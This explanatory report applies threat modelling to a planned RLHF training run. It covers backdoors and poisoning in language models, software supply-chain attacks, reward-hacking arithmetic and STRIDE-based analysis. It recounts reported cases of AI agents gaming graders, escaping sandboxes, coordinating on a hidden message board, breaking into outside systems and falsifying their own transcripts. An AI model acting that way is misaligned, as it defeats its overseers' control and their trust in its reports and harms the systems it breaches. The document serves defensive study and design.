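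RLHF is unlikely to remove a backdoor already in the starting model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later adaptation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which a range of safety training methods also failed to remove them. The RLHF objective suggests why. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the policy never produces the harmful answer during training, so the reward model never gives it a low score. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also helps preserve the backdoor.

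In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious phrases in it, and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's internal attention and narrow its range of outputs. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It would probably work poorly on Lazarus, which involves no training and so leaves no poisoned examples to memorise.

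Comparing weights is more promising. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The comparison can reveal implanted neurons because they involve large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them, though one of its researchers said that reliable detection requires the original weights.

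Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. This is a fair criticism, and an attacker could presumably also try to spread an edit across more weights.

For the planned run, comparing model versions can help detect tampering only if the company has a copy from before the change. If an intruder edits a checkpoint during the run, the company can compare it with earlier checkpoints. But if the downloaded base model already contains a backdoor from the supplier's own training, the company has no clean original, and comparing its finished model with the download will not reveal the backdoor.

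### Confirmed incidents

The confirmed attacks of 2026 have been more conventional than these experiments. In the two most relevant to the planned run, the malicious code stole credentials and did not target labels or weights.

LiteLLM is an open-source library for connecting software to AI services. On 24 March 2026, malicious versions of it appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, passed on reports that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran a credential-stealing script every time Python started. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explained that installing the package was enough to trigger the script, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined the package within hours.

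LiteLLM said that someone may have compromised a user's PyPI account. The wider campaign had begun with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* cites an analysis by Datadog, a monitoring company, that dates the attack on Trivy to 19 March, LiteLLM to 24 March and Telnyx, another package, to 27 March. A security scanner is therefore another outside component for the company to list, especially if it can read publishing keys.

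Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was among the victims. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the company confirmed the incident and was investigating it with outside experts. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, including videos that purportedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor declined to say whether the incident was connected to these claims or whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data. teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the material.

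The planned run's labelling vendor could have the same problem, and the company could lose its annotator instructions through a package the vendor installed, even if it chooses its own packages carefully. If the vendor gave an answer like Mercor's, the company would have to decide for itself whether to train on labels delivered since the breach. A contract can at least require the vendor to report a breach promptly and say which systems and files the intruder could reach.

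A similar attack compromised a trusted publisher's package. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package reached PyPI on 17 November. The framework kept working normally while the added code copied credential files for several services, including Hugging Face, and read the settings of up to 300 other running processes, where programs often keep their keys. The code also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it received any. After PyPI quarantined the first version, the attacker uploaded the second.

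A key stolen from a training job might give an attacker the write access to the checkpoint store needed to tamper with a checkpoint, as in a Lazarus-style edit. The company should therefore treat a stolen key as a threat to the model's correctness, and check what an attacker could have changed with it before resuming a run.

### What each control proves

The company can pin its dependencies by listing the exact version of every package it will install, including the packages that other packages need. It can also record each file's hash, or fingerprint, and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match. This ensures that the company installs only the files it approved, but those files could already have been unsafe when it approved them.

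Pinning to an earlier version would have blocked the malicious releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework, because they had new version numbers. A rule against installing any release less than a week old would probably have blocked them too, but only because other people found the problem first. Both measures delay security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve an urgent update.

An internal mirror, which holds copies of approved packages, makes these rules easier to enforce. It also helps stop coding agents, which the company's engineers may use to write the pipeline, from installing unapproved packages. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes an experiment in which researchers registered unclaimed package names that appeared in files. Within an hour, their harmless test package was running at a Fortune 500 company,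 and a few dozen other cases followed. Coding agents were among the programs that installed it. A job that can install only from the mirror would have failed with an error.

Hashes can protect checkpoints as well. The training job can record each checkpoint's hash in a log that people with access to the checkpoint store can't edit, then check the hash before loading the file. The release process can make the same check to confirm that the company is releasing the weights it tested. These checks detect a replaced file, but they don't detect a bad checkpoint saved by a compromised training job, because the job would record a valid hash for it.

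Digital signatures add evidence of a file's origin. A publisher signs a model or dataset with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file was signed with that private key and hasn't changed since. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, Microsoft is developing signatures that confirm a model's integrity for Foundry, its AI platform. A valid signature doesn't show that the file is harmless. A thief could have signed it with a stolen key, or the publisher could have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. The labelling vendor could also sign each delivery, which would reveal changes made in transit but not an annotator's false labels.

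Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package. It would help the company notice a package that someone uploaded from a stolen account without using the project's normal build. It offers less protection when an intruder controls the source code or the build system, because the record will then accurately describe how the malicious package was made. Bansal claims in *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* that one credential-stealing worm exploited provenance records to get past integrity checks. This weakness is real, but the post is a short summary and weak evidence that the worm exploited it.

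Signed provenance and hashes can also miss harm that comes from what a file says or does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of add-on "skills" for AI agents, whose side effects a hash check on dependencies can't reveal. A poisoned coding task can likewise match its published hash, so someone has to read the tasks. The company should then pin the version of the dataset it reviewed, because the publisher can change the dataset afterward.

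Read-only access to the comparison store would not have stopped Entezami and Naseh's tool, which can flip the copies of the comparisons in memory. However, the stored dataset would have remained intact, so the company could have retrained with a different library.

Giving each job separate credentials limits what an attacker can do with stolen ones. The reward-model job needs to read comparisons and write its own checkpoints, but it doesn't need the key that releases a model to the product. The jobs also need to run in isolation from each other, since the agent-framework malware read the settings of other processes on the same machine. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which makes development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new access tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored keys after an attack is not enough. He recommends deleting build environments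 after each job and using credentials that expire within an hour. A training run lasting days would have to renew them, and the company training the model would need to limit what the renewal service can grant.

Paulsen also advises blocking outbound connections to anything not on an approved list. The agent-framework malware sent the data it collected to a public web service that a training job doesn't need to contact, so such a list would probably have stopped the transfer. It would work less well against an attacker who used an approved service. For example, if the company approves an outside logging service for training metrics, malicious code could send stolen keys to an account on that service. Keeping logs in the company's own storage removes that route.

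## The model in training as a source of harm

Programs written by the policy run on the company's machines during training. Even if nobody has tampered with the pipeline, these programs can read hidden tests, change results or use an exposed key. Reinforcement learning uses only the score, so it makes such programs more common whenever they score better than programs that do the task as intended.

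### How training strengthens a cheat

In the planned run, the policy will write several programs for each coding task, and the unit tests will give each program 1 for passing or 0 for failing. A common training method compares each score with the average for that task:

advantage = score − average score of all attempts at the task

Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a task with a faulty test that no correct program can pass. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. But if one program overwrites the file of test results and scores 1, the average score is 1/16. The cheating program's advantage is then 0.94, and each honest attempt's is −0.06.

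The same cheat gets a much smaller advantage on a task the policy can usually solve. If 12 honest programs and one cheat pass, each of the 13 has an advantage of 0.19. Training therefore rewards cheating most strongly on tasks that are broken or too hard.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model offers little protection against cheating. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a program that scores 1 over one that scores 0 by e^10, or about 22,000. A cheat that the reference model tries once in 10,000 attempts would appear in about 69% of attempts on the broken task.

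Real training stops short of this, and the policy has to produce the cheat by chance before training can reinforce it. If 100 of the 2,000 tasks are faulty, one pass through the data includes 1,600 attempts at them. A cheat that occurs in one of every 10,000 such attempts then has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once. Over ten passes, the chance is about 80%.

The possible cheats harm different assets.

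| What the policy's program does | Asset harmed | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Returns stored answers to the test inputs | Policy weights, because the policy learns to imitate a solution | The tests use the same few inputs every time |
| Reads the expected answers from a file | Hidden tests | The program and the tests share a disk |
| Overwrites the result before the trainer reads it | Graders | The program can write where the grader writes |
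| Uses a key to reach another system | Credentials, and everything they open | Someone left the key in the sandbox |

OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident includes examples from training. One agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the copying. Another agent had to give a social-media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It obtained administrator access to the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

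The timestamp task was faulty, and OpenAI expects some faulty tasks in any large run. It tries to fix them, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

OpenAI also used automated monitors to review the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July incident. As that run went on, agents probed their environment outside the limits of their tasks more often. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training reinforced this behaviour, which may have contributed to what the model did later. OpenAI is right to be cautious, because it had no comparison run in which cheating went unrewarded and it had improved its monitors after learning what to look for.

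### The July 2026 incident

The incident happened during an evaluation, not a training run. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

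An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity. OpenAI had trained it while agents in training were already communicating and reaching the internet in unintended ways.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

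METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents already knew how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by an unintended method. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. METR bases its conclusion partly on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning. However, its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

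Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. This fits the arithmetic of the coding tasks, where cheating gains the most when honest attempts fail.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop the run.

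In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs, but those leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped the evaluations only after another alert on 19 July.

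The next incident, on 20 September, happened during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The breach was much smaller than July's, when agents broke into another company's systems. But in a training run, any reward the agent earned with outside help could have made it more likely to seek such help again.

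OpenAI responded by pausing its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

### What late correction cost

OpenAI had to rebuild its protections while research was under way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Engineers had to assess each research workload before it could resume, and some workloads needed further changes. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the incident and the models derived from it.

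OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its new monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models on the work it covers.

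OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, and the monitors might do worse against behaviour that OpenAI hasn't studied.

These figures are only partial evidence of what OpenAI lost by acting late. It would have had the 20% overhead anyway if it had monitored all this work from the beginning. The pause was also partly a response to early evidence that another model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI reports great cost and delay but gives no total, and it doesn't estimate what the same protections would have cost at the design stage. The interrupted training and the abandoned research model are the clearest losses from correcting the design late.

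OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes the offline environments the company now uses. Agents can still use browsers, other software and coding tools, but they work with a stored copy of web material, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains. They can communicate only with authorised agents.

Before settling on this design, OpenAI had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI set AI agents to attack its defences, and that in almost every one of these services the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, and that it used their findings to strengthen its defences.

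An offline environment would be much cheaper for the planned run than for OpenAI. OpenAI needed a copy of the web because its models learn to browse, but the planned run's 2,000 coding tasks need only a programming language and some packages, which fit in a container image.

### Whether to list the model as an adversary

One view is that designers should assume the policy will do anything it can, and should therefore treat it like any other adversary. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security company NCC Group, takes a similar position. It argues that a machine-learning model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same system, and that designers should deny the model anything they wouldn't give a threat actor, because its behaviour is probabilistic and they can't rely on it to restrain itself.

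In the planned run, models fill all three positions. The policy's weights are an asset, the reward model is a control because it scores answers, and the policy is a possible source of harm because its programs could damage the grader. nccdavid's analysis covers finished applications that receive text from outside attackers, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover training without an attacker.

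OpenAI's experience supports treating the model in training as a possible source of harm. The company had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended). It also has its strongest models attack the sandbox to test whether it can contain them.

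One objection is that the word "adversary" implies intent, whereas the policy in the coding example produced a program that happened to score well. The label could also hide ordinary specification errors. If the team blames the policy for overwriting a result, it may strengthen the sandbox but leave the faulty test in place, and the test will reward the next program that cheats.

There were many such errors in July. Some tasks were impossible, which METR says was unintentional, and the scorer worked differently from its published description. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using its customer-facing system prompt and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, whereas better instructions would be unlikely to stop a determined human intruder.

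Specification errors don't explain all of the agents' behaviour. METR found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others refused. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. Even so, a team that expects harm only from badly written tests might let the policy's programs write to the log that the team will later use to investigate them.

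The company can combine the useful parts of each view by leaving the policy out of its list of adversaries but describing the policy's access and abilities as carefully as an adversary's, with "a higher score" as the objective. For each threat from the policy, the team should also identify the fault that would cause the harmful behaviour to be rewarded. For example, if the policy could pass a task only by reading the hidden tests, the team should move the tests out of reach and repair or remove the task.

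Assuming the worst also requires fewer precautions for a model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model is unlikely to discover new flaws in a well-maintained sandbox, but it could easily learn to read an answer file left there. OpenAI requires its new monitoring only for tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July evaluation. The company training the smaller model could reasonably choose cheaper checks and have a stronger model try to escape the sandbox before training begins.

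### What the design should settle before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The planned run is much smaller, but its threat model should still settle the following points before anyone writes the training code.

**Network access.** Blocking direct internet access is not enough. The workloads in the July incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared internal services, and OpenAI concluded that this left indirect routes out. The sandbox should be unable to open any connection, including to the company's own services and other sandboxes. A separate control on the cluster's network should enforce the same rule in case someone misconfigures the sandbox.

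The sandbox should contain no working keys. The trainer can send a program into the sandbox and collect its output without giving the program access to storage or the model hub. OpenAI is adding decoys that trigger an alarm. The company building the pipeline could do the same with little effort by leaving a useless key in the sandbox and alerting staff if it ever appears in a program or its output.

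The sandbox should run the policy's program on the test inputs and return the program's answers as plain data. A grader on another machine, which the program can't read or change, can then compare them with the expected answers. This takes more work than running the tests and the program together, which is the default in many testing tools.

An error message such as "expected 42, got 0" reveals the answer if the policy sees it and can try again, so the policy should receive only a pass or a fail. Moving the grader doesn't stop a program from storing answers to familiar inputs. To prevent that, the grader needs to generate new inputs each time.

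Models need a safe way to respond to impossible tasks. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A carelessly designed reward would encourage models to give up on hard tasks. For example, if the policy earns 1 for solving a task and 0.3 for declaring any task broken, it does better by giving up on every task that it has less than a 30% chance of solving. The company could give this reward only on tasks that its staff have confirmed are broken.

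The trainer should save every program, its score and any attempted connection in storage that the policy's programs can't reach. It should write these records from outside the sandbox, because OpenAI's logging connections turned out to be possible routes to the internet.

The company can also plant 20 impossible tasks, such as writing a function that returns both 4 and 5 for the same input. Any program that passes has tampered with the grader or found a bug in it. If the policy cheats on 1% of attempts, 16 attempts at each task have about a 96% chance of exposing it. The trainer must leave these scores out of its updates, or it would reward the policy for cheating.

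The same caution applies to graders that judge how the policy solved a task. In July, agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. If a policy loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the policy may learn either to stop cheating or to hide it. At least one check should therefore stop the run or alert a person without affecting the score.

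**Who can stop a run.** In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had evidence of the problem and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The company should let any engineer on the project stop training without permission and require someone else to approve restarting it. It probably has nobody to answer alerts overnight, so the run should stop automatically if the model passes an impossible task or attempts a network connection. A false alarm would waste a few hours on the rented cluster, and the run could restart from its last checkpoint.

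## Listing and ranking threats, and answering them in the design

The invented company now has a data-flow diagram, lists of assets and adversaries, and a collection of published attacks, but it doesn't yet have a list of threats that it can defend to a reviewer. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. The team can, however, show which questions it asked about each part of the design and what it concluded, so that a reviewer can look for missing questions.

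### STRIDE and the comparison store

STRIDE provides one set of questions for this step. Microsoft developed it in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Each letter stands for a kind of threat that breaks one property a secure system should have. The table applies all six to the comparison store.

| Category | Property it breaks | At the comparison store |
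|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | Authenticity | Someone with the vendor's stolen password uploads a file, and the company accepts it as the vendor's |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Correctness | An employee swaps preferred and rejected answers after the import checks |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | The same employee deletes the access log and denies touching the labels |
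| Information disclosure: reading what should be secret | Secrecy | An intruder copies users' conversations |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Availability | Someone deletes the comparisons the day before training |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions one shouldn't have | Authorisation | A training job that should only read the store obtains permission to change it |

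A team doesn't have to ask all six questions about every element it has drawn. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes a mapping in which a process is open to all six kinds of threat, but an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation. A data store is normally open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and some analysts add repudiation. Under this mapping, the table's spoofing row would move to the import process and its elevation of privilege row to the training job, which are also where an engineer would have to fix those threats.

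STRIDE's reference book contains 12 trees of ready-made threats, and the analyst crosses out the branches that contradict the team's assumptions. For example, if the team assumes that the sandbox has no network access, the analyst crosses out every threat that needs a connection, and has to restore them all if the assumption turns out to be false.

The categories work less well for people who misuse permissions they legitimately have. Scandariato and colleagues define tampering as illegitimately modifying the application's resources. An annotator who marks risky advice as better than a refusal may not meet that definition, because the company pays annotators to record choices. An analyst who applied all six categories literally to the comparison store could therefore miss this threat. The flattery problem fits even less well, because the users who prefer flattering answers are honest and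 nobody has broken in.

### Asking how an asset can fail

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, analyse possible failures before applying the STRIDE categories. Their method, STRIDE-AI, borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers in the aerospace and car industries use to find the ways a product could fail. The people responsible for an asset first write down what it is for and what it must not do. The team then lists the ways it could fail, with causes and effects. Finally, a security analyst translates each failure into STRIDE's terms.

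For the company's comparisons, the purpose might be "to record which answers careful people prefer, on the subjects our users ask about". The possible failures follow almost directly from that purpose: someone could flip labels, the data could miss a subject, users could outvote annotators on questions where flattery is tempting, or one mistake in the instructions could mislead all 200 annotators. A machine-learning researcher could write most of this list without knowing STRIDE, and it includes both threats that the categories missed.

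Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power stations. Data-logging cards at the stations sign the sensor readings, so the analyst could cross the injection of false readings off the list of threats. Label flipping stayed on the list because the energy company adds the labels later, on its own platform. The planned run has the same gap. The company planning it could record a hash of every prompt and answer before sending them to the vendor, but the hashes would not reveal wrong labels, because the vendor adds the labels afterwards.

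Mauri and Damiani's method of assigning failures to threat categories is less convincing. They define availability as the model producing useful outputs, so they classify badly written requirements as denial of service. Flattery by the model might count as denial of service too, but that label wouldn't help anyone fix the problem, so the team can record the failure and leave the category blank.

Jaal and Bahsi (2025) object in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* that failure analysis is complex for security staff who don't know it, and that STRIDE-AI doesn't make clear how threats relate to the diagram. They keep ordinary STRIDE and concentrate on drawing the machine-learning parts properly. Their example is a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to help doctors make decisions. They drew the whole system, then analysed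 the four processes, one data store and nine data flows that belong to machine learning.

The way each study drew the model affected which threats STRIDE prompted the analyst to consider. Some earlier studies drew it as an external entity, which raised spoofing and repudiation but not theft or replacement of the model. Jaal and Bahsi drew the model registry, which holds each version of the model, as a data store, so their analysis covered theft and replacement too. The planned run's checkpoint store should also be drawn as a data store for this reason.

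Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats: ten to data flows, three to the data store and five to processes. Eight were attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoning, and ten were conventional, such as flooding the registry with requests, so a team working only from research on attacking models would have found fewer than half. Four experts from the researchers' professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant, but also mentioned rogue employees, human error and backdoors. The researchers accept that insider threats deserve another look.

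Two of their simplifications would cause an RLHF team to miss threats. They left out the people who label data, although they acknowledge that labelling adds ways to attack the system. They also skipped every element that exchanges nothing across a trust boundary. In the company's diagram, the flow from answers to reward model to policy update stays inside the cluster, so a team that followed this rule would never examine it, even though a compromised training library could change the rewards there.

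### Starting from attacks or from assets

A team can also build the list from published catalogues of attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base, breaks attacks on AI systems into steps and gives common techniques for each step. NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning and their mitigations. Jaal and Bahsi used it as one of their sources for threats such as poisoning.

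Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe how an analyst uses such a catalogue. For each attack, the analyst asks whether someone could carry out every step against this design, and lists the attack if so. To answer properly, the analyst has to know about weaknesses in every system the attack passes through, including the vendor's and the cluster operator's systems, which the company can't inspect.

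Their alternative is to analyse the assets once, using the degrees of control described earlier, and then check which attacks that control would allow. For example, the team might record that a compromised training job can make arbitrary changes to saved checkpoints. That entry covers replacing the policy, editing a few of its neurons and returning the run to an earlier state, as well as variants that nobody has published yet.

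A catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS misses harm that involves no attack, such as harm from a mistyped β, an impossible coding task or honest users who like flattery. A list based on assets is limited by what the team can imagine. Few teams would work out on their own that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor, or that a "connection refused" message can trigger one. Most would probably write down "someone edits a checkpoint" and assume that testing would reveal the edit. They would also miss threats to any asset they forgot to list.

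Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider the approaches complementary, and using both is sensible if the team starts with the assets. Asking about the secrecy, correctness and availability of each of the 15 assets in the company's first table takes 45 questions, most of which have quick answers. The team can then check its list against the catalogues. Each catalogue entry either matches a threat already on the list, adds a new one, or gets a line explaining why it doesn't apply. Those explanations are the team's best evidence that its list is reasonably complete.

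Ready-made methods for AI systems don't yet replace this work. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) selected eight relevant papers from 337 candidates. They applied three of the methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports using language models. They then compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common threats compiled by security practitioners.

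The three methods found different threats, and they gave limited help with software supply chain risks and human-centred security problems. A pipeline that depends on a downloaded model, an open-source library and 200 annotators is exposed to both. These findings come from a single case study of a system that uses models but doesn't train any, so the methods might miss still more in an RLHF pipeline.

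### How many threats analysts miss

In the classic study of human analysts, now a decade old, Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science to apply STRIDE to a digital newspaper system. The study ran over three years of a university course, and nobody used a threat-modelling tool. In the first two years, ten small teams worked from about 50 pages of documentation on an early design without security controls. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar system that already controlled who could log in and what they could do.

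The researchers concluded that STRIDE isn't hard to learn, but is relatively time-consuming and leaves many threats undetected. The study examined only STRIDE and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have done better. Because the participants were students, it is good evidence that capable beginners overlook threats even with a checklist, but much weaker evidence about experienced analysts.

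Checking a threat analysis is also difficult. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that written descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether the analysis is complete. The company should therefore give its reviewers the design document and the full wording of each threat along with the diagram.

### Threat models written by language models

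Language models can now do some of this work. The most favourable test is in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). It used two deliberately insecure applications, AzureGoat (seven known security flaws) and VulnBank (63). The researchers gave an architecture diagram, a data-flow diagram and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE. For each tool, an expert then counted how many known flaws matched at least one threat it had listed.

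| What the tool received | AzureGoat | VulnBank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagrams | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagrams | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | Not needed | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documents | Not needed | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | Not needed | 58 of 63 |

In Adamov and colleagues' main comparison, the merged result covers 65 of 70 flaws, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. The diagrams alone cover 53, which is still a clear lead. Much of that lead comes from VulnBank's AI customer-support feature, where Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws.

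The score also has no penalty for wrong or irrelevant threats, so a tool could raise it by listing more threats. Adamov and colleagues argue that threats without a matching flaw may still be valid, and that ThreMoLIA's own checking step removes invented ones. Someone on the company's team would still have to read every threat the tool lists. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

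Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two applications that use biometric login. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. Prompting mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying models.

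The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Teaching applications contain typical flaws, which will appear many times in a language model's training data, whereas the extra threats an expert finds are more likely to depend on the details of one system. Much of what matters in RLHF depends on such details, like how the vendor assigns subjects to annotators.

Models have also made mistakes when sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the most accurate of five models classified 72% of threats to mobile networks correctly. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to be reliable. Developers have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A wrong category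 also does little harm if the threat is on the list.

Using one model to check another is hard to validate. In *ThreatForest* (2026), language models write trees of possible attacks and a panel of language models scores them. A judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one level on 97.6% of ratings. The panel and the judge could still be wrong in the same way, as the paper acknowledges. *ThreatForest* also doesn't measure how often the models invent threats that don't apply.

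Shared blind spots can make a simple estimate of how many threats a team has missed too low. If two analysts work independently, the total number of threats is roughly a × b / m, where a and b are the numbers each analyst found and m is the number both found. In VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 54 flaws with some documents, 52 with more, and 58 when the two lists were merged. If merging only combined the lists, they had 48 flaws in common. The formula then gives 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that the two lists together missed almost nothing, but the true total was 63.

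The estimate is too low because lists made with the same tool and model tend to miss the same threats. A security engineer and a machine-learning researcher would make a better pair, since each knows about failures the other doesn't. The company could use a language model as a third analyst, giving it the diagram and asset list after the people have written their own lists. If the model runs on an outside service, the team should add that service to the diagram, because it will receive a description of every weakness in the design.

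### Ranking threats

A common ranking method, also from failure analysis, rates each threat from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The last factor is there because harm that nobody notices can continue for longer. Mauri and Damiani likewise suggest considering severity, frequency and detectability.

Suppose the team rates the threat of annotators steering the model on one subject at 8 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection. It rates a backdoor from the base model's original training at 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection. Multiplying the ratings gives the annotator threat a priority of 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 and the backdoor a priority of 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. The backdoor ranks lower, even though it is as severe as the scale allows and the company has no way to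 detect it.

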